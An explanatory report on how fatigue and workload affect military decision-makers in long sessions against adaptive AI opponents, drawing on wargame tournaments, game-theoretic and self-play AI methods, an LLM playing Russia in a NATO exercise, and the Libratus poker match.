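# Fatigue and error in military decision-making against adaptive AI opponents

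## What do workload, fatigue and error mean when the opponent is a machine?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which human players make decisions and see the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and try out plans. The enemy is usually played by other people or by a scripted opponent, which is software that follows rules fixed in advance. Armed forces have begun to use adaptive opponents, which are machines that change their play in response to the situation or to the human players' actions. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports on one that the US Marine Corps chose for a competition due to run from December 2026 to April 2027.

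An officer might command a simulated force against such an opponent from breakfast until late evening. By the end, the officer would have been awake for perhaps sixteen hours, with wandering attention and a sense that small decisions were large ones. The machine does not tire, and by then its play may fit the officer's habits better than it did in the morning. In Huskey's *The Henry Protocol*, a work of fiction, a Marine colonel fights for 14 hours and 35 minutes against a computer adversary that gets harder with every problem he solves. The word "tired" is too coarse to explain how much worse a real officer would decide late in such a session, or in what way, because it covers several conditions with different causes and cures. The mistakes that follow also depend on what the machine is there to do.

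### Opponent and adviser

AI can also work on the officer's own side. An AI adviser analyses a situation or recommends actions to a human, who decides. In a command staff, its recommendations often concern courses of action, the candidate plans that the staff develops and compares. Researchers use the term human-machine teaming when people and automated systems share a task and depend on each other's output. AI can be both opponent and adviser in the same event. Players in the Marine Corps tournament fight an AI opponent and then question a language model during the after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change.

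Fatigue harms play against a machine fairly directly, because each poor decision changes the position from which the machine computes its next move. A tired player can repeat what worked earlier in the day against a scripted opponent, but doing so against an adaptive one is risky. Tired people nevertheless seem prone to perseveration, which means continuing with a rule or plan after the evidence shows that it no longer works. In an experiment described in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022), participants sorted cards by a hidden rule that kept changing, and those who had first done a mentally tiring exercise took longer to adjust. Card sorting is very different from fighting a carrier battle, but both require people to notice when an approach has stopped working.

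Adaptation also makes it hard to measure fatigue from the score alone. If the opponent gets stronger during the day, a player who loses more in the evening may be tired, or may be playing as well as ever against a better opponent.

With an adviser, the outcome depends mainly on how the tired officer handles the advice. Good advice can cover for a lapse, so an officer might be badly fatigued for hours without it showing in the results. Then the adviser makes a wrong recommendation, and the officer accepts it because they are too tired to check it. Mistakes with an adviser in real operations can also get people killed, whereas a mistake against a training opponent loses a game and may teach the officer something.

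### Workload, fatigue and sleep loss

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the person's capacity at that moment. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, defines it as the cost to the human operator of meeting the mission's requirements. Because workload depends on capacity, it can rise while the task stays the same. A stream of reports that an officer handled easily at nine in the morning may be too much at nine at night.

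Mental fatigue is the state that prolonged, demanding mental work produces. People feel it as tiredness, and it sometimes worsens their performance. *Fatigue and management of warfighter mental endurance* (Rabat, Van Cutsem and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a state with the *potential* to reduce performance, so someone can feel exhausted and still do the job well for a while. Time on task is how long a person has worked at a task without a break. Experimenters often extend it to induce mental fatigue, but it is a duration rather than a mental state. Sleep loss means too little sleep or too many hours awake, and it impairs people whether or not they have been working.

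Distinguishing mental fatigue from sleepiness is useful in practice because their remedies differ. A change of task can reverse mental fatigue, according to Rabat and colleagues, whereas the main remedy for sleepiness is sleep. Moving from the operations desk to another job might therefore help an officer after six hours of hard decisions but do little after a night without sleep.

Workload also does not rise and fall with fatigue. A well-rested officer who sat down ten minutes ago can be overloaded if three attacks arrive together, and would need extra staff rather than a nap. A sentry, by contrast, can tire while having little to do. Rabat and colleagues report that in laboratory versions of sentry duty, errors increase after about two hours even in well-rested people, and caffeine delays the increase by only about an hour. However, Hart notes that people can report extremely high workload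 on watch-keeping tasks that look undemanding from outside.

In a long session, time on task and time awake increase together. An officer who starts at seven in the morning and plays until nine at night has spent fourteen hours on task and at least fourteen hours awake, so a bad decision at the end could come from either. The two also interact, and Rabat and colleagues warn that together they can markedly degrade performance. Some experimenters get around part of the problem by giving one group a tiring but irrelevant task while another group waits, then giving both the same test. Hinss and colleagues contrast this with the more common design, in which the same people keep working and mental fatigue can't be distinguished from time on task. Practice also complicates that design because people often improve at first as they learn the task, which hides the early effect of fatigue.

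### Measuring workload and alertness

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and a colleague introduced in the 1980s. A person rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. They also compare the scales in all fifteen possible pairs, picking the one in each pair that is closer to their own idea of workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. An officer who picks mental demand in all five of its pairs gives that scale a third of the total weight. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the raw ratings. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared the two methods and found the simple average more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the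 rest. Hart concluded that researchers could use either method.

The questionnaire has no "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Ratings are relative, and doing a hard task can change how people rate the next one. An exercise director therefore can't use a particular score to decide when to stop a game.

Bodily signals haven't solved that problem. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator study in which 14 experienced F-16 pilots reported increasing effort over the mission. Measures of brain activity, heart rate and skin response explained only 2.2% of the variation in reported effort. Human observers may be better at detecting mental fatigue. Rabat and colleagues describe a test in which military evaluators tried to put four video clips of a person in order of increasing fatigue. They got the whole order right 45% of the time, compared with 4%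 expected from guessing.

The standard test of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance test, a ten-minute reaction-time task. A signal appears on a screen at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a key as fast as possible. The *Foreword* to a collection honouring the sleep researcher David Dinges credits him with inventing the test and notes that it requires no learning, which makes it convenient to repeat. In the version described in *The effects of one-night sleep deprivation and one-night recovery sleep on endurance*, a response of 500 milliseconds or more counts as a lapse, and one under 150 milliseconds counts as a false start because nobody reacts to a signal that quickly.

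The test has two limits that matter for wargames. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* treats it as the gold standard for attention changes due to sleep loss, but adds that scores also change with time on task, so a poor result doesn't identify the cause. And it measures whether someone is alert enough to respond promptly, which is a precondition for good command decisions and a long way short of a measure of them. (Shortening the test to fit a busy exercise is risky as well. Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022), in *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity Relative to the*, ten-minute version, followed 83 adults through sleep loss and recovery and found the short form an inadequate stand-in.)

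### Counting errors

An error of omission is failing to act when action is needed, such as a lapse or, on a larger scale, leaving an air-defence battery idle during a raid. An error of commission is acting when one should not, such as a false start or, on a larger scale, firing on a neutral ship.

A count of total errors can hide a shift from errors of commission to errors of omission. Hinss and colleagues cite a study of professional train drivers who worked simulated eight-hour shifts. As fatigue went from none to moderate, the drivers made more errors of commission, such as braking more than they needed to. When they were extremely fatigued, they stopped making those errors and made many more errors of omission. If command staffs behave the same way, which nobody seems to have checked, a very tired staff might look calmer than a moderately tired one.

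Signal detection theory gives a way to score both errors at once. Suppose an officer must say whether each radar contact is hostile. The hit rate is the share of hostile contacts that the officer calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that the officer also calls hostile. Detection sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean. With 90% hits and 20% false alarms, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.12. If hits fall to 80% while false alarms stay at 20%, d′ drops to about 1.68, and the officer has become worse at telling hostile from harmless.

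Now suppose that hits fall to 80% and false alarms also fall, to 10%. Then d′ is 2.12 again. The officer misses more attacks than before, but only because the officer now demands more evidence before calling anything hostile. New instructions might correct this change in caution, but they won't restore lost sensitivity.

The separation is valid only if the internal evidence for "hostile" and for "harmless" follows normal distributions with equal spread, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. This is hard to verify when targets are rare, and some researchers instead use a measure called A′, which doesn't require that assumption.

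An officer also has to know which judgements to doubt. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their wrong ones. Suppose two analysts each classify 16 of 20 contacts correctly. Analyst A reports low confidence on the four mistakes and high confidence on the rest, while Analyst B reports the same high confidence on all twenty. A commander can use A's confidence to decide which calls to recheck, but not B's. Fleming and Lau distinguish metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive bias, which is a person's overall level of confidence. People can be good or bad at telling their correct judgements from their wrong ones whatever their overall confidence. Fleming and Lau also point out that common measures of metacognitive sensitivity fall when the task gets harder or performance drops. A fatigue researcher therefore has to rule out that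 tired people are simply making more errors before concluding that they have lost insight into them.

### Relying on a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy deserves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency, a related problem of attention, as a failure to monitor an automated system adequately. Roughly, a complacent officer doesn't look at the evidence behind a recommendation, while a biased officer looks at it and defers to the machine anyway. Either can lead to an error of omission, where nobody acts because the system raised no alarm, or an error of commission, where the officer follows the system when it is wrong.

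Complacency seems to depend on having other things to do. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues review, people doing several tasks were most complacent about aids whose reliability was high and constant, while reliability made no difference for people doing a single task. Those with several tasks had shifted their attention to the work that wasn't automated. This is discouraging for command, because a staff officer in a command post nearly always has such work. Checking a very reliable system less often also isn't obviously irrational, so some researchers judge complacency against an optimal rate of checking rather than by whether an error got through.

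The goal is calibrated reliance, which means using an aid as much as its actual accuracy warrants in each case. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, measure the two ways a person can fall short of it. Misuse is the share of the aid's wrong calls that the person accepts, and disuse is the share of its correct calls that the person rejects.

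Reliance has to be judged case by case, because an overall acceptance rate that matches the adviser's accuracy can hide errors. Suppose an adviser makes 50 recommendations, of which 40 are right, and an officer accepts 36 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The officer has accepted 80% of the advice, matching the adviser's 80% accuracy, but has rejected 10% of the right recommendations (disuse) and accepted 40% of the wrong ones (misuse).

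### The combination that nobody has tested

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put military decision-makers through a long session against an adaptive machine opponent and measured how their fatigue and errors change. The closest published studies each lack at least one of these features. Armed forces may have run unpublished trials, and a small study could escape notice because the literature is scattered.

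Smith and colleagues kept active-duty personnel awake for about 24 hours, but the machine was a detection aid and there was no opponent. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. The AI helped to analyse that game, and individual players may not have played for all 20 hours each day. Research on computer opponents has often addressed other questions. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026) reviews experiments on whether people enjoy playing humans more than computers, and only two of the studies it covers told players that the computer was an adaptive learning algorithm. The Marine Corps tournament has the right players and the right kind of opponent, but it has barely started.

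Officers very likely tire when playing against a machine, but it is hard to predict whether adaptation makes this worse. An opponent that keeps changing its play should raise workload and so bring fatigue on sooner. It may also hold a player's interest, and Smith and colleagues cite some evidence that sleep loss harms performance less on engaging, complex tasks than on dull ones. Both effects could occur in the same session, and the existing experiments don't show which would be larger by the fourteenth hour.

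## Where do military personnel face adaptive AI opponents, and how do these opponents work?

The best-documented case is the Marine Corps tournament Mindgame, which Marine Corps University scheduled from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, players log in remotely and fight two scenarios, one between two carrier strike groups (each an aircraft carrier and its escorts) and one featuring a drone swarm. Both run in Command Professional Edition, commercial software that simulates engagements from the end of the Second World War onward, mostly at the level of battles and campaigns. Service members, defence civilians, contractors and allied personnel could apply, and the university gave preference to people who already knew the software, so the players will probably be keener and more practised wargamers than the average staff officer.

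The published rules don't say how long a sitting may last. Mindgame players can face the AI repeatedly, as long as a software licence is available, so a keen player might fit five games into one Saturday. Players who get tired will mostly do so because they chose to keep going. Marine Corps University also runs a tournament between human players, in which a paired match takes three to four hours of play spread over as many as five weeks, so hardly anyone gets tired.

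### Why the scoreboard hides tired play

To appear in the final standings, a player must finish at least five games in each scenario. The organisers average the player's five highest scores in each scenario and combine the two averages. This is a reasonable way to find the best player, but leaving out the lower scores hides nearly all the effects of fatigue.

Suppose a player's scores in one scenario vary randomly around 60, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After ten games, the best five will average about 67. If the player then adds ten late-night games that average only 45, the best five of all twenty will average about 68. The official score rises slightly even though the late games averaged 15 points below the player's normal standard, because bad games are ignored and an occasional good one counts. Ten extra games at the normal standard would have raised the score to about 72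 without any improvement in skill. The rule therefore rewards playing many games, which also tires players.

To detect fatigue, an analyst would need the start time and length of every game, including abandoned ones, and its place in the player's sitting. It would also help to know how long the player had been awake. The organisers presumably hold some of this data, since their after-action review tool uses data from completed games. They have not said whether they will analyse or release it. No results appear to be public as of 5 December.

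### Who built the opponent

The opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a Pittsburgh company. Its founder and chief executive is Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (*Dr. Tuomas Sandholm*, a profile by the think tank CNAS). Sandholm led the project that produced Libratus, which beat four top poker professionals in 2017. Simonite (2019) reported in *Wired* that he founded the company to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government use, including wargames, and that the company won a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million.

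This link makes it likely that the Mindgame opponent derives from poker research, but doesn't establish which techniques the opponent uses. Harper quotes the Marine Corps announcement, a recruiting notice that mentions "computational game-theory techniques" and says the AI "adjusts its strategy as the game unfolds", but gives no technical detail.

Other teams built AI players for this family of software before Strategy Robot did. In 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory ran an open challenge to build them for the commercial version of Command. NSIN (2021), the Pentagon innovation office that helped run the challenge, quoted its own programme manager as saying that the results had "shattered expectations", but this is a sponsor's opinion rather than a measure of how well the AI players performed.

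### Opponents that solve the game in advance

A game-theoretic solver looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each of the three moves at random with equal probability. A widely used method for finding equilibria in much larger games builds on regret matching, which two economists published in 2000. In a tutorial for students, Neller and Lanctot say the methods that grew out of regret matching revolutionized computer play of bluffing games.

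Regret here is a number. After each round, the program computes how much better each alternative move would have scored against what the opponent actually did, and adds the result to a running total for that move:

R(a) = sum over past rounds of [score that a would have earned − score actually earned]

It then plays each move with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it picks at random.

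*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) works through three rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

- **Round 1.** The program plays rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now (0, 1, 2), so the next probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.
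- **Round 2.** It plays scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have been 1 better and paper 2 better. The totals become (1, 3, 2), and the probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.
- **Round 3.** It plays rock and beats scissors, scoring 1. Paper would have lost, which is 2 worse, and scissors would have drawn, which is 1 worse. The totals become (1, 1, 1), and the probabilities 1/3 each.

The program lands on the equilibrium after three rounds by luck. If it now plays paper and loses to scissors, the totals become (3, 1, 2) and rock's probability jumps to a half. The latest probabilities can go on swinging like this indefinitely, but their *average* over all rounds settles down if both sides learn this way. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) states that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if each player's average regret is at most ε, their average strategies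 form a 2ε-equilibrium. In a 2ε-equilibrium, neither player could gain more than 2ε per game by switching strategies.

Plain regret matching keeps a running total for every complete plan, which specifies what to do in every situation that could arise. The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Counterfactual regret minimization avoids this by keeping separate totals at each decision point, which covers all the situations that look identical to the player. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives a guarantee that the error shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds of computation. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many rounds, though in practice the method converges much faster.

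Even so, a carrier battle has far too many decision points to list. For games with hidden information, Johanson (2016) describes one remedy, which is to solve a simplified version of the game and translate the solution back into the full game. The translation can introduce weaknesses that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also requires that one side's loss be the other's gain. A scored carrier duel can meet that condition, but a real crisis may not, because both sides can lose.

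A program can learn this way before the match or during it. Usually it plays against itself for a long time, then uses the resulting average strategy against the human without learning further. If it instead updated its totals after every round against the human, it would gradually learn that person's habits.

### Opponents that learn by playing themselves

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and increasingly chooses those that lead to wins. In self-play it plays against itself, so nobody has to supply examples of good play. The recent result closest to a wargame comes from Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges 40 pieces in secret and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's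 most decorated player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

Hidden information makes self-play unstable. If one copy of an agent learns to favour rock, the other learns paper, the first moves to scissors, and the two can keep cycling without settling. Sokota and colleagues damped these cycles by linking the size of each update to the strength of regularization, a penalty on extreme strategies. Both are large early in training, so the agent improves quickly without becoming unstable, and both shrink later, so it can settle on a precise strategy.

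During a game, Ataraxos chooses a move as follows:

1. A network that Sokota and colleagues trained on self-play games proposes likely identities for the enemy's hidden pieces. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, so it samples plausible ones and doesn't list them all.
2. For each sampled arrangement, the program plays candidate moves forward a little way.
3. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions are.
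4. The program adjusts its usual probabilities towards the moves that came out well, for this one decision only, and draws its move from the adjusted probabilities.

The program therefore computes every move afresh, but its strategy stayed the same throughout the match. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses over 20 games. A former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program, but it still took 85% of the available points, counting draws as half. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks, partly to prevent fatigue. That was sensible for measuring the program's strength, but it means the match can't show how a tired expert plays against such an opponent.

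Training the Stratego agent cost only a few thousand dollars, so money won't keep such opponents out of military training. A simulator that is both fast and accurate is harder to get. The Stratego simulator performed millions of updates per second, and a detailed model of sensors, weather and missiles will be much slower. Velazquez, in *Automation of Wargaming Capabilities*, describes commercial wargame software that the Marine Corps had adapted to run either with a person watching or unattended in bulk, for uses that include machine learning. An agent could practise in this software, though possibly much more slowly than in a board game.

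### Language models in the role of an enemy

A language model can play a country without a simulator. The organiser describes the country, its aims and the situation in words, and the model writes what the country does next. Each turn, the model receives an account of what the human players did, so it can respond to their actions, but the model itself normally doesn't change between turns or games.

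*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a test of this approach by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The players had thirty minutes each turn to reach a majority decision. If they failed, NATO took no collective action, but countries could still act alone.

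The prompt assigned numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the largest going to the Putin regime. It also included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The weights could change during the game; for example, a violent act by NATO added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight. A human gamemaster checked each decision for obvious errors but didn't rewrite it.

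The attachés, and four specialists on Russia who reviewed the game afterwards, found much of the play recognisable. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, an export ban on Arctic crude and staged footage that cast the boarding as aggression. Some players then wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument. Some also said that the speed of the model's responses put them under constant pressure. A human enemy team needs time to confer, which gives the other side a rest that it doesn't get when a model responds at once. Over a long day, losing that rest might matter more than the quality of the model's moves.

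The main criticism was that this Russia was too rational. It escalated step by step and never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate, emotional move, whereas the specialists expected more volatility, symbolic gestures and games of chicken. Wolfe offers two explanations: the escalation penalty rewarded caution, and language models tend towards measured, consensus-style answers because of the text they learned from. The test used only one model, one prompt and one game, so it can't distinguish between them. The difference matters to organisers because rewriting a penalty is much easier than retraining a model. ChatGPT 4.0 was already well behind the best models at the time, so newer ones may behave differently.

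Participants also noticed that Russia kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. The adjustments of 0.1 were too small to produce different patterns of behaviour. The model's individual moves responded to the players, but its overall course hardly changed, so a team that realised this could have stopped worrying about provoking it. An opponent with adaptive rules can therefore be nearly as predictable as a scripted one. Some moves also contained factual errors. For example, the model offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and cited a maritime safety convention for a protective zone that the convention doesn't provide for.

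All of this evidence is expert opinion on one game, with no human-played Russia for comparison. Five turns with half an hour of deliberation each add up to about two and a half hours, but Wolfe reports no measure of workload or tiredness, so the game provides no direct evidence about fatigue.

Some researchers let language models learn between games. The agents in *Agents of Change* (2025) refine their own strategies for the board game Catan. That paper's review of earlier work found that language models reasoned well about single steps but struggled with long plans, though this may be less true of the models available at the end of 2026.

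### What the human has to do against each kind of adaptation

How an opponent learned to play doesn't determine how it will change once a human starts playing against it. A self-play agent may be frozen or may keep training, and a solver may or may not build a model of the human player. Three forms of adaptation place quite different demands on that player.

Ataraxos adapts by **replanning**. It changes its moves as the situation changes, while its strategy stays fixed. A human player has to pay attention to read each position properly, but anything they have learned about Ataraxos, including its weaknesses, will still be true days later. A tired player who falls back on a sound plan may do tolerably well.

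**Repair** means that the opponent, or its developers, fix weaknesses that play has exposed. Libratus did this overnight during its poker match. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes such weaknesses in Go, where people have found ways of playing that would lose to a near-beginner but easily defeat a self-trained program. Against an opponent that repairs itself, a trick that has been working can suddenly stop working. The player has to notice the change, decide whether it was bad luck, and drop a method that they may have spent hours developing. Perseveration is harmful here. The repair may well happen overnight, and the player may not have slept before facing the changed opponent.

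**Exploitation** means that the opponent builds a model of a player and targets their habits. One design compares the player's moves with a library of known strategies and uses the best reply to the closest match. Suppose someone plays paper half the time in rock-paper-scissors and the other moves a quarter each. An equilibrium player breaks even against them. An exploiter who always plays scissors wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. But if the human notices and switches to rock, the exploiter loses every round until it changes. Norris (2012), in *An Opponent Based Statistical Exploitation Module*, explains that modelling opponents lets a program profit from weak ones but exposes it to strong ones, while near-equilibrium play is hard to exploit but doesn't exploit anyone.

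(That last point needs a qualification. In rock-paper-scissors no move loses to the equilibrium on average, so poor play costs nothing against it. In a game like Stratego, many moves are simply bad, and a fixed strategy collects from them without having any model of the player.)

Against an exploiter, the human has to track the enemy's patterns and deliberately vary their own. People find it hard to be unpredictable even when rested. Fatigue may plausibly make an officer's play more repetitive, though nobody seems to have tested this in this setting. If it does, an exploiter would become more effective as the officer tired. A fourteen-hour session therefore looks most dangerous against this form of adaptation, although a rested expert also has the best chance of setting a trap against it.

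The Marine Corps description of the Mindgame opponent establishes little more than that it replans. Craft's *Strategy Robot*, an entry in a company directory, lists "opponent exploitation AI" among the firm's products, so the company may well have the capability. No public source shows that the tournament version uses it, or that the opponent changes between December and April. Without that information, even a researcher with a complete log of games couldn't tell whether players did worse because they were tired or because the opponent was stronger.

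### The Space Force and the Chinese military

Less public information is available about other armed forces. The US Space Force has engaged the company Slingshot to build AI adversaries for orbital wargames, according to a headline in an industry news round-up in Rwizi's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* There seems to be no public account of how these adversaries choose their moves or of anyone playing against them.

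The Chinese military has described training against an adaptive AI opponent. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026), a report in the armed forces' newspaper, covers a Rocket Force brigade that upgraded its training simulator with AI. Chinese exercises call the enemy "blue", and the brigade now trains against an "intelligent blue force" that fires simulated munitions while the positions of real troops and equipment feed into the virtual battlefield. In the episode the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft approached at 1,000 metres. The commander ordered jamming, which failed, and the crews tracked the aircraft as it closed from five kilometres to one.

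The brigade complained that its older system felt like a video game and lacked the tension of a fight in which nobody can risk hesitating. Its leader said that the enemy now seemed to be right in front of them, and that crews could feel what it is like to be outwitted. If so, the upgrade has raised workload on purpose. The new system also records which crew reacted slowly and where coordination broke down, which is the sort of data a study of fatigue would need. However, the newspaper gives no figures from these records, no comparison with the old simulator, and no explanation of how the blue force makes decisions. In the one engagement it describes, the exercise's controllers announced that the jamming had failed, so it is unclear how much of the enemy's performance came from the software and how much from the staff running the exercise.

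## What happened when experts played strong machines for days on end?

The closest thing to a natural record is a January 2017 poker match in which four professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against the program Libratus over 20 consecutive days in a Pittsburgh casino and lost heavily. Like officers in a long wargame, they were trained, cared about the result, and faced an opponent that had information they couldn't see and repaired its weaknesses overnight. Nobody seems to have tested their alertness or logged their sleep, so the evidence about fatigue comes from interviews and the running score.

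### Twenty days against Libratus

The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet over four rounds, up to everything they have. Both sides started every hand with $20,000 in play money, and one of them had to bet $100, the "big blind". Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, reduced the role of luck by splitting the humans into pairs and dealing the cards so that whatever one partner held against Libratus, Libratus held against the other.

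Fortune (2017) reported a plan to play from 11 am to 7 pm, but according to FA Magazine, each player had to finish 1,500 hands a day, which often took until after 10 pm. McAulay spent an average of 22.4 seconds thinking about each hand, or 9.3 hours a day, and even Chou, the fastest, needed 6.8 hours. After playing, the players ate, studied the day's hands together and planned for the next day. Aupperlee (2017), in *No bluff*, reports that McAulay called fatigue a factor, and describes the players returning to their screens after "a couple of hours of sleep". That phrase may be loose, but if it was literally true of most nights, sleep loss probably hurt them more than the hours of play did.

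The organisers let the players decide how many days the match would take, when to have breaks and whether to stop early if they felt tired or sick, which they rarely did. The players chose 20 days in a row. Brown and Sandholm think this was probably their best option, because a day off would have given the program more time to repair itself. A scripted opponent doesn't improve while a player rests, but against one that repairs itself, a player has to weigh recovery against the extra time a break gives the machine.

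To repair Libratus's strategy each night, software picked three opening-round bet sizes based on how often the four players had used them and how far each was from the nearest size for which Libratus already had a computed answer. A supercomputer then worked out a strategy for each. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm describes these as the top three holes that the professionals had found and exploited. Libratus largely did not model the players' own habits.

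The players found this hard to believe. McAulay told Aupperlee that when a player started calling every bet, Libratus stopped bluffing. At home, these players use on-screen statistics about their opponent, but they didn't have them while playing at the casino. In Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*, McAulay says that without the numbers he couldn't tell whether Libratus was folding less or he was being paranoid. The players would stick to their plan until they could check the data that evening, and McAulay thought the delay cost them a lot of money.

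Libratus led for the first three days, but the humans fought back and were within $50,000 of it after day six. That night they agreed to reraise every hand, a plan Kim said they would never use online. They did so all the next day and lost badly, which they blamed partly on bad luck. They had made the plan in high spirits after a good day, and Les said they had a reason to expect that size of reraise to work, so fatigue may not explain the decision, even if it looks like tired judgement in hindsight.

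Engadget, Aupperlee and Digital Trends between them give the lead at five points:

| Point in the match | Libratus's lead |
|---|---|
| After day 6 | about $50,000 |
| Day 9 | $459,154 |
| Start of the third week | about $750,000 |
| Start of the last day | about $1,560,000 |
| End | $1,766,250 |

Poker players usually state a margin in big blinds per 100 hands, so that they can compare matches of different lengths and stakes:

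$1,766,250 ÷ $100 = 17,662.5 big blinds

120,000 hands ÷ 100 = 1,200 blocks of 100 hands

17,662.5 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands

This is a large margin between experts. For comparison, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) mentions that Kim had beaten another top specialist by 13.87 over 15,000 hands.

### How much of the slump was luck?

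At 6,000 hands a day, the humans lost about 1.4 big blinds per 100 hands over the first six days and about 20.4 over the remaining fourteen. Exhaustion could explain the heavier losses, but these figures alone don't establish that.

Luck could explain a good deal of it. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for the whole match, but only as a rough guide, since both sides kept adapting. Assuming a two-sided test, this implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. For a single day it implies about 18, or some $106,000, so a lead can easily move by $100,000 in a day with no change in how well anyone plays. The difference between the two parts of the match is 19 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of between 8 and 9. A difference of just over two standard errors would normally be decent evidence of a real change. But day six is a natural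 place to split the match only because the humans had just done so well, and splitting there exaggerates the difference. These numbers suggest to me that something got worse for the humans, but they don't show what it was.

Kim's own account doesn't settle the question either. On the evening before the last day, he told Engadget that he had played very badly the day before, when he was upset and frustrated and "made a lot of big mistakes", but that he had since halved his deficit. If accumulated fatigue had caused the mistakes, the following day should have been at least as bad. Frustration or bad luck could have passed overnight. Kim finished with the smallest loss of the four, less than $86,000.

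By then the players had decided to rush through the remaining hands. They lost more than $200,000 on the last day, which may have been more because they had given up than because they were too tired to play well. Les told Aupperlee that everything he did seemed to lose, which was demoralising. Officers who keep losing to an AI opponent might stop trying in the same way, and their scores would look much like those of exhausted people.

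### The humans won a similar match in 2015

Two years earlier, Les and Kim had played against Claudico, an earlier program from the same laboratory, together with Doug Polk and Bjorn Li. The match lasted 13 days and 80,000 hands. The humans finished $732,713 ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Carnegie Mellon University called this a statistical tie. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

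The working days were much the same as in 2017. Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) describes play from 11 am to 10 pm, followed on many nights by several hours of study. Each player played about 1,540 hands a day, slightly more than against Libratus. Near the end they were "a bit loopy", and Kim said they all just wanted to finish. They still finished ahead on nine of the 13 days.

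Length alone therefore didn't decide the result. The extra week in 2017 can't explain the difference either, because the humans were already more than $450,000 behind on day nine. The obvious explanation is that Libratus was much stronger. Claudico rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest size it had a strategy for, so its estimate of the money at stake was sometimes wrong. In one hand it put in about half its chips and then folded cards that it should clearly have played. The humans could look for such errors every night, and even tired players can probably profit from a blunder that large.

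Claudico's developers also changed the program during the match, removing its very large bets because they thought it was bluffing with the wrong hands. This may have weakened it, since Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, those bets had been making money for the program.

### Separating a tired human from a better machine

In 2017 the machine improved while the humans tired, and the score combines the two:

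change in human score = change in human play − improvement in the machine + luck

The change in human play reflects both what the players learned about Libratus, which helped them, and fatigue and discouragement, which presumably hurt them. Michael Bowling, who led a rival poker project, questioned whether people are at their best after playing continuously for nearly a month.

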